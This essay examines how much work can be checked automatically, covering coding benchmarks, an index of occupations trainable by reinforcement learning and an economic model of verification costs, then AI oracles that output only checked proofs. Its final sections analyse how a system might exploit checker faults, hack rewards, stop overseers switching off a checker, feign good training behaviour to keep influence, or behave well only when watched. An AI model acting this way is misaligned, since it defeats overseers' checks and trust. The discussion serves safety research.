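The coding company Cognition has tried to write down more of what maintainers want. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, the grading combines tests, rubrics and new types of verifiers. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

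Some of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a good programmer would fix both, and the grading requires this.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent, compared with 54.6 and 53.3 per cent on the easier version 1.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November. At least 49.1 per cent of its changes must have passed every blocking criterion, because a change that failed one scored zero and no change could score more than 100. The score is not the share of changes that were fit to merge, because a change can earn partial marks.

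FrontierCode shows that people can turn some unwritten expectations into criteria, but that doing so can take forty hours for one change to a program. Spending that long makes sense for a benchmark that many models will attempt, but few clients would do it for a change they need once.

A further difficulty is that users usually want all of their requirements met. The news site Arab48 (2026) reports on a benchmark by researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities, with 273 programming tasks and 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, or between eight and nine per task. GPT-6 Astra met an average of 69.9 per cent of the criteria for each task, but it met all of them in only 26.4 per cent of tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with a probability of 69.9 per cent, it would have completed only about 5 per cent of tasks. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain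 tasks, which is better for users than a small fault in nearly every task. The researchers chose requests that had already given users trouble with AI tools, so these figures probably understate success on ordinary requests.

### An index of work that AI can learn

Software is only a small part of the economy. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) covers nearly all American occupations. It estimates how easily developers could use reinforcement learning to train an AI system on each of 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work.

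They first asked whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, it scores zero. Every other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What earns a 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulation | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is available digitally | 5.8 |
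| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about each step arrive at once | 5.9 |
| Tool access | The work uses text, code or machine interfaces | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | The output is self-contained and somebody can grade it | 6.6 |

If S is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

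(S − 1)/9 × 100,

which runs from 0 to 100. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, scored the tasks, with no human raters. It was given the job title with each task, because preparing a report is different work for a statistical assistant than for a chief sustainability officer. Two other models then scored the same tasks. Their scores for occupations correlated with Gemini's at about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and the three models' scores for individual tasks correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.90.

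This shows that the index does not depend much on which model produced it, but the models could make the same mistakes. The closest thing to a human check is a comparison with an earlier study, in which people rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The correlation is 0.85 across all tasks but −0.10 among tasks that need no physical body, so the agreement comes largely from both studies giving low scores to physical work. People in the earlier study answered a different question, so the low correlation does not show that the index is wrong.

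Data entry keyers rank highest, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and floor sanders. Musicians and chief executives score low relative to the amount of digital work they do, because people disagree about what counts as success and the setting is hard to simulate. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score higher than earlier studies of AI and jobs suggest, because instruments quickly show whether they acted correctly.

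Verification is only one of the index's eight equally weighted dimensions, so the index should not be read as a measure of formal checkability. A task that scores 10 for verification and 5 for everything else has an average of 5.625 and an index of about 51. A task that scores 3 for verification and 8 for everything else has an average of 7.375 and an index of about 71, so it ranks higher even though it is harder to verify. Such cases are probably uncommon, since the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, but the formula allows them.

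The verification score uses a looser standard than a proof checker does. Under their instructions, the models count rubrics and AI judges as verification, and allow for methods that might plausibly exist within five years. Mental health counsellors score above the median occupation, although the paper gives psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested professional judgement. They rank this high partly because so many other occupations consist mainly of physical work.

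People can still check some work that scores zero. A client can use a level to find out whether a sanded floor is flat to within two millimetres, without waiting to see how people use the room. This checks the deliverable against a specification, even though no software can do it alone.

The published figures give a rough upper limit on how much work is digital and has a near-certain automatic check. About 56 per cent of the tasks need no physical body. The 75th percentile of their verification scores is 7, so at most a quarter of them, or 14 per cent of all tasks, scored 8 or more. The share that scored 10, for a fully deterministic check, can't be larger and is presumably smaller. The limit depends on a language model's ratings, and it counts all tasks equally, however long they take and whatever they are worth. Still, it suggests that fully checked work is a modest part of what people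 do.

### Work that people grade

Researchers who want to cover more of the economy have to rely on human graders. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output on more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that consist at least partly of text. People with experience in the relevant job rated each response from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would view it, where 7 meant just good enough to use without editing.

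Across 41 models, 60 per cent of responses scored at least 7, and 27 per cent scored 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's output. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, more than 70 per cent of responses from the best models available in the third quarter of 2025 scored at least 7. Models did worst on legal tasks, at about 50 per cent.

Almost none of these tasks has a formal check, but experienced workers scored the responses to all of them by judging what a manager would accept. Nobody used the responses to run a business, so the study could not detect plans that look sensible but fail.

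Other benchmarks of general work also depend on human opinion. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which covers 44 occupations, professionals compare a model's deliverable with one made by a person, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects, and its evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. These methods can give different results, because a report may be slightly worse than a human expert's but still acceptable, or better than a poor human report but still unacceptable.

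METR's latest results suggest that AI systems are still better at work that a program can score. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its original chart showed this length doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

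In one task that needs judgement, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another such task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can use the results as a reward in training. It warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

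Checkability is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents working without help complete 79 per cent of the company's research tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. Code is easier to test than most work, so being able to test work evidently doesn't make it easy to do.

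These results also make it risky to use benchmarks to estimate how much work is checkable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own warning that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks with a mechanical test of success favour clearly defined tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. Researchers choose such tasks because they can score them, so a benchmark made up entirely of automatically scored tasks doesn't show how common those tasks are.

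### What people can afford to verify

Someone may be able to verify a piece of work in principle and still find it too expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this. They imagine all tasks laid out along a line from 0 to 1, so that a stretch of length 0.3 represents 30 per cent of tasks. For each task i, c_A(i) is the cost of having a machine do it and c_H(i) is the cost of having a person verify the result. The share of tasks cheap enough to automate is

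m_A = ∫₀¹ 1[c_A(i) < w] di,

where w is the wage a person would earn for the work. The share of tasks whose results people can afford to verify is

m_H = ∫₀¹ 1[c_H(i) < B] di,

where B is the most that anyone would pay for verification. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so each integral simply adds up the tasks that qualify. A third quantity, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

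Suppose an economy has ten equally common tasks:

| Catalini and colleagues' name | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | 3 |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | 2 |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | 2 |

Machines could cheaply do six of the ten tasks (m_A = 0.6) and people could afford to verify five (m_H = 0.5), but only three tasks meet both conditions (s_v = 0.3). Catalini and colleagues think firms will be tempted to use machines for the other three of the six anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the harm from hidden faults falls on others.

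They call the difference m_A − m_H the *measurability gap* and treat it as the main sign of danger. In the example it is only 0.1, although three tasks in ten are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. The gap is small because m_H also includes the two artisan tasks, which nobody would automate. If there were three artisan tasks and one tacit task, the gap would be zero, even though the same three tasks would be at risk. Since m_A − s_v is 0.3 in both cases, it seems a better measure of what worries them.

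Their formula for the cost of verification is

c_H = w(S) × t / S.

Here t is the time before it becomes clear whether the work is good, S is the verifier's experience, and w(S) is what someone with that experience charges. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth the money. Experience helps because an expert can often recognise a bad investment without waiting for it to fail.

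But experts also charge more. Suppose t is 20 hours. A verifier with S = 1 who charges $60 an hour costs $1,200. One with S = 3 who charges $240 an hour costs 240 × 20 / 3 = $1,600, even though the work takes a third of the time. If B is $1,400, the firm can afford only the less experienced verifier.

The model also shows why formal checks are so attractive. Catalini and colleagues count any verification a machine can do, such as running a test, as part of the automated work, so the human cost c_H covers only the rest. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people mainly had to read and compare a short statement, so c_H hardly depended on the millions of lines of proof. For the sales plan, t is a year no matter how carefully anyone reads it.

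### Shares of tasks, wages and value

A claim that some percentage of work is checkable can refer to tasks, wages or value, and the three percentages can be very different. Suppose preparing a client's tax return involves ten tasks. Seven are calculations and cross-checks that each take a junior accountant one hour at $30 an hour. The other three are judgements about how the law treats unusual income, and each takes a partner two hours at $200 an hour. The seven checkable tasks are 70 per cent of the total but account for only $210 of the $1,410 in wages, or about 15 per cent.

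Value is harder to divide. Suppose the finished return saves the client $10,000. With correct calculations but routine answers to the three hard questions, it would have saved $4,000. If the judgements had been good but the calculations wrong, the tax office would have rejected the return, and it would have saved nothing. If we value each part by what the client would lose without it, the judgements are worth $6,000 and the calculations $10,000. These figures add up to more than the return is worth because each part depends on the other. So there may be no single correct figure for the share of the value that is checkable.

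The reinforcement learning index gives some idea of how tasks and wages compare, although it measures ease of training rather than checkability. The average index rises from 34 for the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to about 43 for the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 for the highest-paid tenth. These differences are fairly small, so weighting the index by wages would not change the average much.

The pay difference is larger for occupations where language models already save time but reinforcement learning looks difficult. People in those jobs earn $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 across all jobs. But nearly half of them are chief executives, so the difference mostly reflects the high pay of one job whose results take years to appear.

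### Reshaping work to fit the check

The amount of checkable work isn't fixed, because people can change what they ask for. Catalini and colleagues expect this on a large scale. They argue that AI turns more and more of the world into structured data, and that firms can automate any task they can reduce to a metric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention start-ups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a messaging system and a web browser, in which an AI system can practise an office job.

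Sometimes a change of this kind loses nothing. If a firm replaces letters about travel expenses with a form, a program can add up the amounts and compare them with the receipts. The hospital group in the earlier example made a similar change when it asked 500 programs to produce files in one common format.

In other cases the new deliverable doesn't do everything the old one did. An examination board that replaces essays with multiple-choice questions can mark thousands of papers in minutes, and the results don't depend on an examiner's mood. This increases the amount of checkable work, but the exam no longer tests whether candidates can construct an argument, which was part of the essays' purpose.

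Cost also limits how much work people will check this way. Writing the checks is a fixed expense, like the hospital group's shared specification, so it pays only if people use them often enough. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink make the same point about building a training environment. This favours tasks that many people repeat in much the same form, such as payroll, over one-off tasks.

Checkable work may not account for most of the value, even if it grows. When machines make something cheap, people often pay more for the other things needed to use it. Catalini and colleagues predict that income will move towards work nobody has learned to measure, and towards people who verify machine output or accept liability for it.

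Their own equations support only part of this. They combine measurable work M and unmeasurable work N into effective labour:

L = N^(1−α) × M^α.

Let α be one half, so that L is the square root of N × M. If N and M both start at 100, L is also 100. If machines then raise M to 10,000 and N stays the same, L rises to 1,000. An extra hour of unmeasurable work becomes ten times as valuable, and an extra unit of measurable work becomes a tenth as valuable. But there is now a hundred times as much measurable work, so it still earns half of total income. Under this equation, pay per hour shifts strongly towards unmeasurable work, while the division of income between the two kinds of work stays the same.

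The result changes if the two kinds of work must be combined in fixed amounts. Suppose every contract needs one draft and one lawyer's signature, and only 100 signatures are available. Ten thousand drafts are then worth no more than 100, and nearly all the income goes to the lawyers who sign. If clients learn to accept unsigned drafts, the income shifts towards drafting. So the objection is strong where clients insist on human judgement and weak where a good check lets them do without it. Catalini and colleagues chose their equation partly because it is easy to work with, and it cannot show which case is more common.

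They also describe how automation could reduce the amount of work that people can afford to verify. Lawyers, accountants and programmers have usually learned to recognise bad work by doing years of routine work themselves, and machines take over that routine work first. If firms stop hiring juniors to do it, fewer people will have the experience represented by S in the verification formula. Those who have it can charge more, and those who don't will take longer to check the work. A task could then become too expensive to verify, even though the machine doing it is as reliable as before.

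## An AI system that outputs only checked proofs

A proof checker can verify a proof without an experienced reviewer, and the result doesn't depend on whether the proof's source is honest. An AI system that could only submit proofs to a checker might therefore be safe to use even if nobody knew what it was trying to achieve. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote with others, works through this idea to its conclusion.

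### The provability oracle

Alice, one of the two speakers, wants an AI system that only answers questions, called an *oracle*. Bob replies that its safety will depend on how well its builders can give it the sole aim of answering questions, which is hard to define. Alice then proposes restricting its output instead of relying on its aims. Bob objects that a system that writes sentences can manipulate its readers. He adds that a system limited to a few bits could still advise people on which of two AI policies to adopt, and might choose the one that helps a hostile AI system later.

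In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the system tries to prove it from Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual axioms of mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 1 or 0. Burning thermite then destroys the verifier, and nobody ever sees the proof.

Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but he calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but says it would put his own field, the mathematical study of how to make AI safe, ahead by perhaps a month. Its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and a precisely stated theorem has almost never waited more than a week for a proof.

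Alice then proposes letting the system suggest the theorems. Bob thinks this gives up the safety she has gained. Suppose the system knows ten designs for a new AI system and can prove that each one always obeys a shutdown command. Nine are harmless, and the tenth also gives the first system secret control. All ten theorems are true, so the verifier would accept any of them, but the first system decides which design people hear about.

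### What people can learn from one bit

A result of 1 shows that the theorem is provable. A result of 0 shows only that the verifier received no valid proof. The system may have failed to find one or may have withheld it. The system can therefore choose the result for every theorem it can prove, and with 20 such theorems it can produce about a million different patterns of ones and zeros. A comment below the dialogue on Arbital warns that a system that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. People can partly guard against this by also asking for a proof of the theorem's negation. If both requests return 0, they know that the question is still open, but they don't know why.

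An earlier comment compares the oracle to a good SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values makes a formula true. A user can recover a whole solution from one-bit answers by asking whether some solution starts with 1, then whether it continues with 1, and so on.

Factoring works in much the same way. A user looking for the smallest factor of 91 other than 1 knows that it can't be more than 9, and first asks for a proof that 91 has a factor from 2 to 5. There is no such factor, so the user asks about 6 and 7. One of them is a factor, and a third question shows that it isn't 6, so the answer is 7. For a product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each, about 1,024 questions would be enough, if the system can find the factors at all. The system has no influence over which factors people get, because only one answer is right.

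A thief could use such factors to break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. Alice's design guards against the system's aims, but not against the aims of the person who picks the theorems.

### The charge of uselessness in 2026

Alice's example has since come true, though in Lean's logic instead of ZF. People had fixed the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude produced a proof, but Alpöge released the whole proof instead of one bit. A single 1 from a trustworthy verifier would have given the same guarantee to anyone who uses the theorem to estimate how many primes lie below a given number, but it would hardly have helped mathematicians who wanted to know why the theorem is true.

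Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists other results from the same six months: AI systems resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. People had posed the famous problems long before, and the oracle also has to be given its problems.

Proofs about existing software also fit the design fairly well. In the proofs for 123 open-source libraries, Claude made theorems from tests that people had written, often years earlier. A company deciding whether to keep using a library could learn something from a single bit. In cryptography, the developer of the Bitcoin library could likewise have had an oracle check that the existing code meets its specification.

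When the system also writes the program, people receive much more than one bit, and the system has more to choose:

| What people receive | What the system can choose |
|---|---|
| One bit about a fixed theorem | Whether to submit a proof it has found |
| The proof as well | Which valid proof to give them |
| A program that provably meets a fixed specification | Any program that conforms, including the worst |
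| A theorem that the system proposes, with its proof | The subject as well |

Bob's remark about finding the theorems still describes AI safety research rather well. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from September 2026, one participant thought that many of the field's mathematical problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. One example was reasoning about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, which some theories of decision-making seem to need. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so somebody has to decide what would count as a sensible answer before a theorem prover can help.

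AI systems are beginning to think up theorems and problems too. While another participant was writing a survey of the field for mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new theorem while trying. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied how the theorem related to earlier work. These examples weaken Bob's complaint that people must think up the theorems themselves, but make his worry about letting a system suggest them more pressing.

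### Useful, or enough to remove the danger

Bob's test was whether the oracle could protect the world from other AI systems. He never denied that it would be useful to mathematicians. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI (the research group that Karnofsky criticised under its older name), Yudkowsky calls a use of AI that would provide this protection "pivotal". He writes that safety alone is not enough, since even a sponge does nothing dangerous. A careful developer who builds only a weak, safe system does not stop a careless one from building a dangerous system six months later.

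The essay also denies that any AI output could both save the world and be checked by people before they use it. A plan powerful enough to save the world would rely on facts people don't know, so they could not work out its effects by reading it. The sales plan has the same problem on a much smaller scale. People can check whether a proof is valid without working out its effects, but Yudkowsky doubts that any proof would be enough to save the world.

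Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, rejects the test itself in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks AI systems can reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly, even if no single contribution is decisive. He also says that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

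If Christiano is right, a theorem prover does not have to save the world to be worth building for safety. But most of the contributions he has in mind are not theorems. A demonstration of a risk, for example, succeeds only if it convinces someone. So his reply lowers the standard that the theorem prover must meet, but does not show that the prover would contribute much.

### Provably safe systems

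The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expect far more from proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using them to control what machines are able to do. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
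3. Hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without one.

People would write the specifications with help from AI, but AI systems would have no part in writing the checker. Other machines could also require a proof of safety before acting. If terrorists wanted to make a virus, the chips running their AI system, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require such a proof.

This would meet Bob's demand. If all powerful chips refused uncertified code, a careless developer could not run a dangerous system on them. But the protection would come from everybody using such chips, and a proof cannot bring that about. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this and call for mandatory global standards.

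They also argue that only proofs could guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated in some way that a powerful AI system might find. This is true of a computer as a mathematical object, but a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than anyone could check one by one. People who lack a proof therefore can't tell whether the system is unsafe or they just haven't found the proof.

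Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal methods but thinks their supporters claim too much for them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he first objects that AI models are far too large for verification tools to handle. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to extract what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and verify that code. They think it need not be slower or weaker, because neural networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what it does best. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro list automating the extraction as an open challenge and admit that it may require AI as capable as people, which some researchers think would be too late. Tegmark still recommends this route in a later talk, *Provably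 Safe AI*.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a proof about the world needs a model of the world, so the difficulty has "just moved" to showing that the model is accurate. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it has moved to K. His example is the requirement that a DNA synthesiser prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists don't know what all human DNA does, let alone what any new sequence would do in a body. He says that requiring such a proof amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

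A narrower requirement seems much more feasible. A machine could refuse any sequence that matches one on a list of known pathogens, and people could prove that its software always does so, because comparing two strings of letters requires no biology. This would be useful, although a new virus would not be on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro also give the example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, which has a similar limit. A proof could rule out a fault in the login software, but a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

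### The check as a function and the check as an event

Bob considers the oracle safe because a hostile system could do so little through it. The hope behind output-directed objectives is a different one, that a system that aims only at valid proofs would have no reason to be hostile. Two aims that sound almost the same need separating here:

- produce an x for which check(s, x) = 1;
- bring it about that the checker reports acceptance.

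The aim of outputting a valid proof concerns a mathematical relation between a statement and a text, while the aim of making the checker report 1 concerns a computer at a particular time and place. A valid proof is one way to make that computer report 1, but a system could also exploit a fault in the checker, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. It could also replace the statement with an easier one or persuade somebody to install a different checker. A system with the second aim also has a reason to stop people from switching the checker off before it reports, even though switching it off wouldn't affect whether the proof is valid.

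Let A be the event that the checker reports acceptance. A system with the second aim chooses the x that maximises P(A | x), the probability of that event given its output. If the checker works perfectly and x has no other effect on it, then

P(A | x) = check(s, x),

and both aims favour exactly the same outputs. They differ only if some x has a good chance of acceptance without being a valid proof.

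The first aim can also become an aim about the world if someone states it carelessly. Understanding AI describes a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI agent has to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing material for the search. The agent's goal is for a proof to exist, and more computers make that more likely, so it could cause a disaster without cheating the checker.

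The real proof required nothing so drastic, but Yudkowsky still found it alarming and compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. He was judging what such systems can do, and the proof is good evidence for that judgement, but it is much weaker evidence about their goals.

### Why training rewards the event

In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a number stored in a computer's memory after the checker runs. Developers want to reward valid proofs, but the training program can use only that number.

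*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, defines acceptance and correctness separately. It calls an incorrect response that the verifier accepts a "hack". If the verifier accepts every correct response, then

P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(hack),

and training maximises the left-hand side. Suppose 60 per cent of a system's responses are correct and 5 per cent are hacks, so the verifier accepts 65 per cent. If further training changes these figures to 55 and 15 per cent, the verifier accepts 70 per cent. The reward has gone up although the work has got worse.

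*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a language model to write verified programs in Dafny, using rewards from the verifier. Before training, the model's average reward on held-out test problems was only 0.022. The reward rose quickly during training, but the paper warns that the increase measures success with the verifier and not necessarily progress on the original tasks. A program can pass by meeting a weak specification, like the sorting specification that accepted an empty list.

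*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) takes a more favourable view, describing the rewards from exact checks in mathematics and code as reliable and "not directly manipulable" by the model. This is fair for ordinary training, where the model supplies text and cannot directly edit the score that the checker returns. But the model can still produce text that a faulty checker scores wrongly.

### What aim the system acquires

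It doesn't follow that a system trained in this way wants acceptance. Whenever the checker is right, a valid proof earns the same reward whatever led the system to write it. The same was true of the agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. At least four kinds of system could do equally well on ordinary theorems:

| What drives the system | What it does with a false proof that it knows would pass |
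|---|---|
| It wants to produce a valid proof | Discards it |
| It wants the checker to report acceptance | Submits it, if that is easier than finding a valid one |
| It wants something else, and submits proofs so that people keep using it | Depends on whether it expects people to notice |
| It has habits from training but no aim | Depends on what training happened to reinforce |

If hacking the checker succeeds during training, training will favour the systems that do it. But such a system could have learned a habit of exploiting one particular fault without having any preference about what happens to the checker's computer.

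Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that training a system hard on an exact objective does not make that objective the system's aim. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. Christiano agrees that training a system to maximise a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He adds that, above some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence.

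Yudkowsky thinks the example of human evolution defeats any plan that relies on choosing the right reward and getting the matching aim. Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because developers, unlike evolution, can shape training deliberately. He expects that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly at present levels of human ability, though breeding might fail somewhere far beyond them. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance and learn from failures. Neither comparison settles how a theorem prover would turn out, since both concern creatures that had to survive in the world.

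Checked proofs avoid one difficulty that *AGI Ruin* raises. When people give the rewards, a system can earn them by deceiving those people, so a high reward is poor evidence of good work. A proof checker has no opinions to manipulate, and programmers can fix its faults. The reward is therefore better evidence that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show why the system submits valid proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people can check a proof whatever the aims of the AI system that wrote it. This is right for a theorem fixed in advance, but a proof about a program covers only the properties in its specification, and the system's aims may affect everything else about the program.

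### What an accepted proof shows about its producer

Suppose someone thinks it three times as likely that a system wants valid proofs as that it wants acceptance, and considers only these two possibilities. Either kind of system would submit a valid proof of an ordinary theorem with a probability of, say, 0.9. After 100 such proofs, the odds are

3 × (0.9 / 0.9)¹⁰⁰ = 3,

exactly where they started. Harder theorems would not change this, as long as both kinds of system are equally good at proving them.

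An accepted proof that turns out to be false would be more informative. Suppose a system that aims for acceptance would submit such a proof with probability 0.5, and a system that aims for valid proofs would submit it by mistake with probability 0.01. The odds in favour of the system that aims for valid proofs would fall from 3 to 3 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.06, which is about 17 to 1 in favour of the system that aims for acceptance. The false proof would still not rule out a system that has a bad habit but no aim.

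Breitner reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit faults in Lean without being asked to, which is mildly reassuring for the same reason. It would be stronger evidence if the agents had known of a fault and had something to gain from using it. A system with other aims might also avoid exploiting the fault if it suspected that people were watching.

A programmer who needs only the theorem can use the proof without settling any of this. But if a firm is impressed by the proof and asks the same system for a sales plan, the firm has good evidence that the system can solve hard problems but no evidence that it will try to raise the firm's sales.
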